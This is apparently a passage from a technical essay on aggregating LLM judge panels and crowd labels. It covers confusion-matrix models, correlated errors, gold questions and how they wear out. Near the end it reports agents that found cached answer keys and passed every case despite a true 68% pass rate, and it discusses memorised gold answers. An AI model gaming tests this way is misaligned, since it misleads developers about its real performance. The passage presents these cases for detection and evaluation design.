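Gold items fit easily into the loop because step 3 leaves their known answers unchanged. The version King teaches at the Chinese University of Hong Kong includes this rule explicitly, and the software Ipeirotis released accepts gold labels as an optional input. If every item were gold, the loop would stop after one count, and the confusion matrices would be ordinary scores on a set of test questions.

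A handful of gold items is enough to choose between the two orientations. Suppose the three graders judge five gold photographs, and A gets four right while B and C get three each. Under the original solution, each right answer from A is nine times as likely as under the mirror image (0.9 against 0.1), and each wrong answer is nine times less likely. For B and C the factor is 1.5. Together, the five photographs favour the original solution by

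9³ × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 1,640 to 1.

The same five items provide very little evidence of how accurate A is, because a grader who is right 60% of the time could easily get four of them right. As in Liu and colleagues' joint estimator, the gold items determine what comparisons between graders can't, and the comparisons provide the rest of the estimate.

Gold questions also help narrow the imprecise estimate of A's sensitivity. If A misses even one gold shoe, that sensitivity can't be 100%. A grader who is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 gold questions wrong.

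Holding the gold answers fixed doesn't guarantee that the EM loop finds the right solution rather than its mirror image, in which the labels are swapped. If most graders are worse than chance, the majority votes start the loop near the mirror image. Five gold items among 100 may change the estimated error rates too little to move it away, even though the right solution has a far higher likelihood. The requester should start from error rates measured on the gold items, or run the loop from both orientations and keep the solution with the higher likelihood.

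*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) took the first approach. It combined the labels that two language models gave to code comments, and used 400 human-labelled comments to set the starting class shares and confusion matrices. With only two graders, many sets of error rates fit the data equally well, so the result depends heavily on the human labels and on the prior, which favoured accurate graders.

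In the counting step, a gold item has the same weight as any other. Twenty gold items among 10,000 will barely change the estimated matrices, even if the graders do much worse on them than the model predicts. A developer who uses all the gold items in the fit may never notice this difference, so it is safer to leave some out and compare the graders' scores on them with the model's estimates.

### Difficult items and trained classifiers

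The basic model gives a grader the same chance of error on every item of a class, which is rarely true. Whitehill and colleagues' GLAD model (2009) adds item difficulty. In Jin and colleagues' notation, the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−e/exp(d))), where e is the worker's skill and d is the item's difficulty. A worker with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time at difficulty 0 and 68% of the time at difficulty 1. But GLAD has no confusion matrices, so it can't represent a worker who leans towards one answer. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) combines difficulty with confusion matrices, and also allows items to differ in how well they separate good graders from bad and how easy they are to guess. Raykar and colleagues instead train a classifier inside the loop. In their main application, radiologists disagree about whether a spot on a scan is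 cancer, and only a biopsy could settle it. The classifier's prediction from the image replaces the overall class share in step 3, so the estimated diagnosis depends on the scan as well as the radiologists' answers.

### Too late for workers, in time for machines

Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower objected that methods of this kind work on a batch of finished answers, after the platform has already paid or rejected the workers. By then, the platform can't easily recover money from a worker whose estimated accuracy turns out to be 52%, and it can't return lost work to someone it removed unfairly. A running score on gold questions is cruder, but it is available while the worker is still on the job.

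The objection doesn't apply to a panel of machine graders that evaluates finished outputs. The developer can store every verdict, estimate the error rates at the end and recalculate the results with new weights. If a grader proves useless, running a replacement over the same outputs may cost little. A similar objection does apply when a policy model trains on the verdicts as they arrive. By the time the batch is complete, the policy model has learned from the wrong verdicts, and the developer may have to restore an earlier saved version.

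Model judges can also fill in more of the table of answers than crowd workers. A crowd worker may label only a few dozen items, too few to estimate a large confusion matrix. Jin and colleagues mention a task with 120 dog breeds, for which each worker's matrix would have 14,400 cells. They describe statistical models that address this by grouping similar workers and pooling their answers. Every model judge can grade every output, so the number of answers per judge is limited mainly by the number of outputs.

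### AGORA and the problem of few items

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, argues that this limit is serious for model judges. Ahn compared ways of combining scores from five judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models, on tasks with human ratings. The methods combined the scores without using those ratings, which Ahn used only to check how closely the resulting ranking of items matched people's (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match).

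A confusion matrix for a five-point scale has 25 cells, so five judges have 125 cells in total. If each judge rates 50 items, there are only 250 ratings to fill them. Ahn found that with 50 items, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations, compared with 25% for the full set of 1,600 news summaries.

AGORA, Ahn's alternative, describes each item by a single number for its quality, q, and each judge by a discrimination α and a series of thresholds. The probability that a judge gives a rating of at least k is

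1/(1 + exp(−(αq − βₖ))),

where βₖ is the judge's threshold for that rating. A strict judge has high thresholds. A judge with a large α responds sharply to quality, and one with an α near zero gives much the same ratings to good and bad work. For example, with α = 2 and a threshold of 1, the probability rises from 27% to 73% as q goes from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.1, it rises only from 48% to 52%. A judge's influence on the combined score grows roughly with α². Each judge needs five numbers instead of 25, and a prior pushes the α of uninformative judges towards zero.

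| Task and number of items | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, all 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| News summaries, 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue replies, all 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue replies, 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translations, all 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Translations, 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

The figures for 50 items are averages over 50 random subsets. With so few items, Dawid–Skene loses most of its advantage over the plain average on the summaries and all of it on the translations. On 30 other panels of five judges, drawn at random from 14 models, it did slightly worse than the plain average on all three tasks, by 0.009 to 0.019. With 200 items, it matched the plain average or did slightly better.

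The full confusion-matrix model doesn't fail on 50 items, but it usually isn't worth the extra effort. It helps more when some judges are bad. When Ahn added up to eight judges who rated at random, the plain average on the summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while Dawid–Skene fell from 0.533 to 0.469 and AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. On the ordinary random panels, AGORA beat the plain average by less than 0.01 at 50 items, so it is mostly useful as protection against uneven panels. Ahn suggests identifying uneven panels without human labels by checking how much the judges differ in their average correlation with the rest of the panel.

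The comparison may not be entirely fair to Dawid–Skene. Ahn's version treated the ratings from 1 to 5 as unrelated classes, ignoring that a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. It also stopped after ten rounds of the loop. In the shoe example, A's accuracy is 78% after ten rounds, well short of the final 90%. Stopping early may have helped on the smallest sets, however, because it keeps the estimates from running to 0 or 1. Ahn didn't test the versions that pool information across graders, which are designed for thin data.

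A developer can often avoid the shortage by having the judges grade more outputs, since none of the methods needs human labels. Ahn fitted each model to the same 50 items that it then scored, but a developer with thousands of similar unlabeled outputs could estimate the confusion matrices from that larger set. The shortage remains a problem only when outputs are scarce or the judges behave differently on the new ones.

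AGORA fixes the orientation by requiring every α to be positive, so higher quality always raises a judge's expected rating. It can therefore only reduce the weight of a judge who consistently prefers bad work towards zero. A confusion matrix could reverse that judge's ratings and use them, as Ipeirotis did with the over-strict chief executive. When Ahn added two judges that mirrored the scores of existing ones, AGORA's correlation on the summaries dropped from 0.554 to 0.535.

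The weights AGORA learned were a fair guide to the judges' quality. Across the 14 models, they correlated with each judge's agreement with people at 0.65 on the summaries, 0.82 on the dialogue and 0.66 on the translations, which is good enough to draw up a shortlist before paying for any labels. But measured against the human ratings, one open-weight model outside the original panel, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.566 on the summaries, 0.704 on the dialogue and 0.432 on the translations. It matched or beat AGORA's combination of five judges on two of the tasks and trailed it by 0.001 on the other. When Ahn used a quarter of the human-rated items to choose the five best judges and then combined them with AGORA, the panel beat the best single judge by 0.015 to 0.046 on the remaining items.

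## Shared mistakes in human crowds and in panels of models

The Dawid–Skene model and the log-odds weights both assume conditional independence, meaning that graders' mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. Graders who never confer can still violate this assumption if they learned the same wrong rule or if the same kind of item confuses them.

### Two graders with one blind spot

Suppose a set of 100 photographs contains 30 ordinary shoes, 20 boots and 50 other objects. The shop counts boots as shoes. Graders B and C think boots aren't shoes, but they make no other mistakes. Grader A makes random mistakes on 10% of the photographs, whatever they show.

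B and C each miss 40% of the shoes. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss the same shoe 16% of the time. Instead, they do so 40% of the time, because they miss the same 20 boots.

| Who said yes | Photographs | Actually shoes | Chance of a shoe according to Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Only B and C | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Only A | 23 | 18 | 0% |
| Nobody | 47 | 2 | 0% |

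B and C agree on every photograph. If mistakes are independent, two graders who sometimes err must sometimes disagree, so the model estimates that B and C never err and that their sensitivity is 100%, when it is really 60%. It also estimates that 30% of the photographs show shoes instead of 50%, and that A's specificity is 67% instead of 90%. A correctly accepted 18 boots, but the model gives each of them a zero probability of being a shoe. Adding more photographs of the same kind would not correct these errors. A test of fit would not reveal them either, because with three yes-or-no graders the model has enough unknowns to match the votes exactly.

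Medical researchers know this problem well because they use the same kind of model to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, give examples from schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Blood in the urine from another illness can make two different tests wrongly positive, and several tests can miss the same mild infection. Tests that look different can also depend on the same signal. *Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests* compares three tests for river blindness that all detect the same antibody response, so it treats its accuracy estimates as upper limits.

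More graders make it possible to check the model's fit, but the checks are unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million datasets with four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The independence model typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two by 9 percentage points, and by as much as 40 in some settings. As in the boots example, it underestimated how common the disease was and the specificity of the other two tests. One standard check compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicts. It flagged the right pair in 12% of the datasets, and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 65%. A likely reason is that the model attributes the dependent tests' agreement to high accuracy,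 so the mismatch shows up in the other pair.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A formula converts the overlap between graders' mistakes into an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent graders who would provide the same information. Each grader scores 1 on items it gets wrong and 0 on items it gets right. Suppose every grader's score has variance v, and every pair of graders' scores has correlation c. The correlation is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong on the same items.

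1. The variance of the sum of k graders' scores is kv from the graders themselves, plus cv for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs.
2. Dividing the sum by k gives the average score, and divides the variance by k². The result is (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)c).
3. The average of n independent graders would have variance v/n. The two are equal when

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)c).

Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 equal 9/4.128, or 2.18, effective votes. Each added grader helps less than the last. Five graders would give 1.95 effective votes, and an unlimited number would give only 1/0.391, or 2.56. Repeating one model's vote adds almost nothing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of a single Qwen3 model, and at that level nine votes count as about 1.05.

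The formula matters most for margins of error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten model judges compare pairs of responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth 3.5 independent votes. Someone who treats ten votes on each of 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations will get margins too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Counting each pair once is an easy fix. In up to 28% of the samples the researchers drew, counting every vote separately made a difference look statistically significant when counting each pair once did not.

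But the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. In the same study, three leading models had an effective number of 1.41 votes and their majority was right 93.3% of the time, while a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.83 and was right 91.5% of the time. Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent because they make more mistakes, and so make different ones.

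### Nine judges from seven model families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the judges on a typical panel are. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets that test inference from text. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, one sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the other says she is listening to music. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for how one situation led to another. Every item had 100 human labels, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

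| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Prediction for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

To get the prediction, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them and measured each model's confusion matrix in each group. A simulation then drew each model's vote separately from its own matrix for the item's group and took the majority, so the prediction allows for some items being harder for everyone. With ten groups instead of three, difficulty explained more of the shortfall, but at least two-thirds remained unexplained on every dataset.

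All nine models gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent voters would have been right almost every time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51, they all chose the same wrong label.

Using models from different companies barely helped. The correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the effective number from 2.18 to 1.94.

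Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes differently. The Dawid–Skene model scored 70.7% on MNLI, worse than a majority vote. On AlphaNLI it closed 10.5% of the shortfall, the best result for any method that didn't seriously reduce accuracy elsewhere. Weighting the models by their accuracy on gold labels closed less than 1% of the shortfall on MNLI and had no visible effect on the other datasets. A method that also used gold labels to measure the correlations closed a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points.

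Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and that no way of weighting them can make up for it. But the results suggest that the gold labels would be better used to find the best single model and ignore the rest. That would have closed 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and none on MNLI.

### Are people really more independent?

Kohli's human comparison is the most direct evidence that crowds and model panels differ. Panels of ten people had 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. The formula gives about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 for panels of nine people, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for panels of nine models.

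For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 available and treated them as the votes of ten interchangeable people. No real group of ten labelled all the items. This sampling should roughly reproduce the average overlap between two randomly chosen workers, but it can't show whether some workers make the same mistakes as each other, because each simulated person's label comes from a newly drawn worker on every item.

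A more serious difficulty is that the people's own labels define the truth. If 90 out of 100 people misread a sentence, their reading becomes the correct answer, and the ten who read it properly count as wrong. AlphaNLI has two possible answers, so at most half of the people can be wrong about any item, while all nine models can be wrong at once. By this measure, the human crowd cannot have a blind spot that most of its members share. Such blind spots do appear when the truth comes from elsewhere, as with the students in Liu and colleagues' study, nearly all of whom guessed too low on prices. The comparison therefore shows that models depart from the majority reading together more often than individual people do, but not that people share fewer mistakes.

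The comparison is also between a crowd that was screened with gold questions and a panel of models that was not. The crowd's labels come from ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. They built their gold questions from items on which more than 95% of 50 people agreed. Workers took an entry test, which about 40% failed for MNLI and SNLI, and then saw a gold question about once in every ten items. The researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on gold questions fell below 75% or who missed four in a row.

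### How much of the shortfall comes from doubtful answers?

The MNLI and SNLI items were unusually contested because Nie and colleagues chose ones on which only three of the five original labels agreed. Their 100 new labels for each item changed the majority answer for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. For the woman with the headphones, three of the first five people said the sentence implied she was listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 said it didn't settle whether she was.

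When people split almost evenly, the majority label is a poor standard of truth, which probably explains some of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that people disagreed on most. The shortfall was 7.6 points on AlphaNLI, whose items were not selected for disagreement, and 6.8 points on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key. These two figures are a better guide to the effect of shared mistakes on ordinary tasks.

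The low effective number of votes is harder to explain away. It was 1.99 on RewardBench and 2.67 on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed.

All nine models are now out of date, but newer ones don't look more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were together worth 1.41 independent votes. The models came from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The errors of five much weaker open-weight models had a correlation of 0.20 on the same pairs.

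Mistakes in the answer key could produce much of that difference. Suppose three judges are each right 97% of the time, with fully independent mistakes, but 5% of the key is wrong. Good judges will then be marked wrong on the same faulty items. They will appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59, very close to what Hossain and colleagues measured. The researchers found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the weaker panel, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models had helped to produce some of its labels. This doesn't prove that the key was faulty, but someone would have to check the shared errors by hand before attributing the 0.56 correlation to the judges.

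### Shared wrong answers across hundreds of models

Multiple-choice questions allow a test of shared mistakes that depends less on difficulty. The test takes only the questions that two models both got wrong and checks whether they chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

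Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. When one model's answers served as the key for grading another, their shared mistakes counted as correct. This inflated the scores of most models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company.

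Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too, so chance is a low standard of comparison. Faulty answer keys also contribute. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models had chosen the same "wrong" answer, and found that six had a faulty key or more than one right answer. But these were only seven of more than 12,000 questions, so faulty keys probably don't contribute much to these averages.

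The pattern also appears in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but 15 people guessing independently among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's view that the models collectively know the answers.

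### Modelling what the judges have in common

If judges' errors are not independent, a statistical model can try to describe the dependence. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the output's true quality, other influences shared by several judges, and noise. Length is a typical shared influence. If many judges favour long answers, their scores will rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to quality.

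CARE uses no gold labels in its basic form. It uses the way judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from broader factors that affect many of them. It weights the judges by how closely they follow the strongest broad factor, on the assumption that this factor is quality. A second version sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors are roughly independent, then uses agreement among the groups to estimate how judges score good and bad outputs, with and without a shared distorting influence.

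Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small models on 12 datasets. The headline error reduction of up to 26.8% is relative to a majority vote on a rating task, where averaging the scores is the more natural choice. Relative to the average, the reduction on the same data was 9%. Results on yes-or-no and preference questions were more mixed.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
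|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-Safer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The second version beat the majority vote on all six datasets, which is good evidence that modelling dependence can help. The first version did worse than the majority vote on three. Dawid–Skene lost 15 points on two datasets, which is consistent with it treating shared mistakes as a sign of accuracy, and gained about 10 on another. A developer without gold labels would not know which of these results to expect on a new task.

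The central assumption fails when graders share a bad blind spot. When B and C both reject boots, the strongest factor the graders share is the narrow definition of a shoe. The scores alone are not enough to tell which shared factor is quality and which is bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using a small set of human-rated items when the assumption looks doubtful. In their test with meaningless answers, a majority of judges accepted an answer consisting only of the phrase "Thought process:" 67% of the time, while CARE never accepted it. But when the whole answer was the word "Solution", CARE only reduced the acceptance rate from 56% to 37%.

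Medical statisticians reached a similar conclusion two decades ago. Paul Albert and Lori Dodd compared ways of modelling dependence between tests. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, the estimated error rates depended on the model, yet researchers could almost never tell from the data which model was right. When they knew the true diagnosis for even a small percentage of patients, the choice of model mattered little. Koukounari and colleagues likewise concluded from simulations that researchers need some true diagnoses where infections are rare.

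### How many labels it takes to learn a pattern

A developer with enough gold labels doesn't need to know why the judges err together. The developer can list every combination of votes in a table and record how often the labelled items with that combination were right. In the shoe example, the table would show that 18 of the 23 photographs accepted only by A were shoes. A requester who followed the table would get 93 of the 100 photographs right, compared with 80 for a majority vote and 90 for A alone.

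The number of possible combinations of answers grows quickly. Three yes-or-no graders can produce eight, but seven judges who can each answer "first", "second" or "tie" can produce 2,187, so many combinations will have one gold label or none.

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, from June 2026, tested when the full table is worth using. It used seven judges on four benchmarks, fitted each method with 20 to 800 human labels, and set other labels aside to choose the judges and compare the methods. Simpler methods, which mostly give each judge a weight or average the votes, had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of those the difference was too large to be explained by chance. The simpler methods don't have to assume independence, because they can learn from the labels to give two similar judges less combined weight. They would also solve the shoe example, where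 the best rule is to accept a photograph if anyone says yes.

The table won on data the researchers built so that the right answer depended on a combination of six judges' votes and no single judge was informative. With 16 labels, 77% of new items had a combination of votes that was not in the table. With 512 labels, none did, and the table's squared error had fallen from 0.224 to 0.061. Real judges rarely behave like this, so the example is mainly useful for showing how many labels a complicated pattern requires.

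For a moderate budget, the paper suggests spending a quarter of the labels on choosing judges, half on fitting the method and a quarter on checking it. With 200 labels, only 100 would go towards learning how to combine the judges' votes. A pattern of votes that occurs on 1% of items would appear about once among them.

Hossain and colleagues had limited success with a similar number of trusted labels. They used about 100 to choose between a plain majority vote and rules that discount judges whose errors coincide. The procedure chose the majority vote on all eight collections of factual claims, so it avoided a bad rule but didn't find one better than the majority vote.

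### Putting the shared errors into the gold set

Gold labels expose a shared mistake because they don't depend on the graders' votes. About four of 20 gold photographs chosen at random would be boots, so B and C would each score around 80%, whereas the Dawid–Skene model had estimated their accuracy at 100%. If the shop had built its gold set only from trainers and sandals, B and C would have scored 100% on it too.

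Even a random sample can easily miss a rarer blind spot. If the blind spot affects 1% of items, a random set of 100 gold items has a 37% chance of including no affected items. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 gold items. A developer who suspects a particular weakness can look for items that would expose it, or make them. *JuryProbe* (2026) uses corrupted factual claims to measure how often a whole panel accepts the same falsehood, and checks the riskier acceptances against source material.

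The gold labels also have to come from a source other than the judges. If a developer saves money by treating unanimous model verdicts as gold, any mistake all the models share becomes part of the answer key.

Developers face a related trade-off when choosing which outputs experts should read. In Kohli's MNLI data, the panel's majority was wrong on 37% of the items the judges disagreed on and 9% of the unanimous ones. Experts who read only the disputed items would find about four times as many errors per item as they would among the unanimous ones, but they would miss the 29 items on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer. To find those, a developer has to have experts label some of the unanimous items too.

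## What happens when the known-answer items are recognised

Gold labels can expose mistakes that all the graders share, but only if the graders treat gold items like any others. In crowd work, graders become less likely to do this the longer a job runs.

### How gold wears out

Suppose the shop has 50 gold photographs, and one in every ten photographs it shows a worker is gold. After 500 photographs, the worker has seen all 50 gold ones, and they start to repeat. Each worker normally sees an ordinary photograph only once, so a repeated photograph is probably gold. Workers also learn which items are gold from the corrections they get when they answer them wrongly.

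Recognising gold items distorts the scores of honest workers too. If a worker who is right on 90% of items and another who is right on 60% both remember the gold items they missed, both will score 100% when the requester reuses the set, and the requester can no longer use it to tell them apart.

If a worker recognises a share r of the gold items and gets all of those right, then

score on gold = r + (1 − r) × accuracy on ordinary items.

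A worker who recognises 40% of the gold questions and flips a coin on the rest scores 70% on them on average, enough to stay in a job with CrowdFlower's cutoff. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application that Dai and Brydon filed in 2012, describes the extreme case, in which a worker knows all the gold answers and gets a perfect score on them while guessing everything else.

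In 2011, Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower reported that workers' accuracy fell from 97% to 85% over four jobs, while their accuracy on the gold items stayed acceptable. The share of wrong answers had risen fivefold. If both figures came from spot checks of 100 items, the usual size at CrowdFlower, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The cause is less certain, because a worker who is right 85% of the time would pass a 70% cutoff without recognising any gold. A lenient standard may therefore have hidden part of the fall.

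Workers can also identify gold questions by comparing the items they have seen. Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that this can work when the gold set is small, although workers in their experiment did not neglect the other items.

CrowdFlower's scaling runs used different amounts of gold.

| Ordinary items per gold item | Accuracy |
|---|---|
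| 10 | 95% |
| 17 | 89% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 7 | 92.5% |

Accuracy was lowest where gold was scarcest. This could easily be luck, though it would also be expected if gold keeps workers careful. A check of 100 items can't give 92.5%, so suppose the check with that result covered 200 items and the others covered 100 each. Four jobs with the same true accuracy would then differ at least this much about 39% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 95% to 89% would require about 320 checked items in each job.

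### Keeping gold fresh

The obvious remedy is to replace gold questions that workers recognise. Appen advises requesters not to reuse test questions across jobs, because long-term contributors may learn the correct answers to questions they got wrong. Google's application describes software that retires a gold item after a set time or number of showings. The software also withdraws items on which workers disagree too much, since these are probably matters of opinion.

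Replacing recognised gold questions requires a steady supply of new ones. Programs can create them by altering solved items, and Google's software also promotes ordinary items to gold when enough reliable workers agree on the answer. If three workers are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make independent mistakes, their unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. But if all three think boots aren't shoes, the software would add boots to the gold set with the wrong answer and then mark down workers who answer correctly.

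A requester can instead limit how much each person does. If there are 50 gold items and one in ten items shown is gold, a cap of 500 items per worker prevents repeats, provided the cap covers all jobs that share the gold items. The cap is a serious drawback where a few experienced people do most of the work, because they have to stop when they reach it.

Appen also lets requesters keep some answers secret. A worker who misses a secret question gets no correction, so nothing marks it as a test. Secret questions don't affect the worker's accuracy score or get the worker removed, and the requester has to calculate the results by hand from a report. The requester can still use them to estimate how much of the familiar gold a worker recognises. If a worker scores 95% on familiar gold and 75% on equally difficult secret questions, the formula above implies that the worker recognised about 80% of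 the familiar ones.

The most dependable defence is to audit ordinary work by having an expert label a random sample of the items workers have already answered. Workers can't give these items special care, because the sample is chosen only after they submit their answers. When accuracy is near 90%, an audit of 100 items has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Each audit needs new expert labels, but the requester can reuse the audited items as gold questions for other workers.

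Google's application also proposes adjusting the share of gold questions by trying one rate, then another, and comparing the accuracy of the work. The CrowdFlower runs show that checks of 100 audited items would be too small for this comparison, because the software would mostly be responding to noise.

### A grader with no memory

A frozen language model retains nothing between separate calls, so repeating a gold item does not by itself make the verifier more likely to recognise it. A developer doesn't need to cap the number of items a verifier grades or rotate the gold items to prevent recall from earlier calls.

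The software around a model can reintroduce memory. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which language models rewrite prompts and other models grade the changes. Wahi restarts the models each round so that only written records carry over, but within a round the model that drafts a change keeps its conversation through up to three attempts. Wahi warns that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better tailored to that grader. A verifier that keeps past corrections in its prompt could similarly learn the gold answers, as crowd workers do.

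A model can also learn gold answers before testing if they enter its training data. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, note that data from established benchmarks may appear in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Partly for this reason, they built their own test data from obscure Czech and Slovak facts. By the same formula as for workers, a verifier that is 80% accurate on new outputs but has memorised the answers to 30% of the gold scores 86%. If a new release raised the score this way, a developer could mistake the rise for better grading. Testing on freshly labelled outputs would reveal the mistake, and keeping the gold set private makes memorisation less likely.

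A tool that can read files may be able to look up the answers instead of memorising them. In one of Wahi's systems, agents found cached answer keys and passed every case, although their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi now plants "canary" cases that no honest analysis could pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. A developer could add a few such items to a verifier's gold set and give them arbitrary answers, which a verifier could match consistently only if it had seen the key.

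### Fitting the prompt to the gold

A developer can fit a grading prompt to the gold set even when the model has no memory of the items. Someone who tests 20 versions of the prompt on the same gold set and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Suppose every version is really right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The best version's average score on the gold set is then as follows.

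| Versions tried | 50 gold items | 100 gold items | 400 gold items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| 20 | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 50 | 92% | 89% | 84% |

Versions of one prompt usually agree on most items, which reduces the effect. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 versions would score about 84% on average on 100 items.

Revising step by step can be worse, because lucky changes accumulate. Suppose a verifier gets 60 clear gold items right and is right on half of another 40 borderline ones, so it scores 80%. Each revision reverses its verdict on one borderline gold item, picked at random. The developer keeps the revision if the score rises and undoes it if the score falls. After t revisions, the expected number of mistakes left on the gold is

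20 × (39/40)ᵗ.

The expected score is 88% after 20 revisions and 94% after 50. On new items, each revision corrects as many borderline verdicts as it spoils, so the true accuracy is still 80%.

Kochelka and colleagues seem to have run into this problem. They needed a judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a text reported a set of facts. They labelled 540 texts themselves and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to their labels, testing it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They then gave the final prompt to several models and tested it on 108 texts they had held back. The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily. It is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

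| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |

Only DeepSeek did much worse on the held-out texts, which suggests that the revisions had corrected its particular mistakes on the tuning texts, not that the held-out texts were simply harder. Some of the drop may be chance, because DeepSeek's exact matches with the human ratings fell only from 55% to 48%, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The choice of judge also affected the study's conclusions about whether models report facts less faithfully when the facts contradict what they know. This effect was three to four times as large with DeepSeek as the judge as it was with Kimi.

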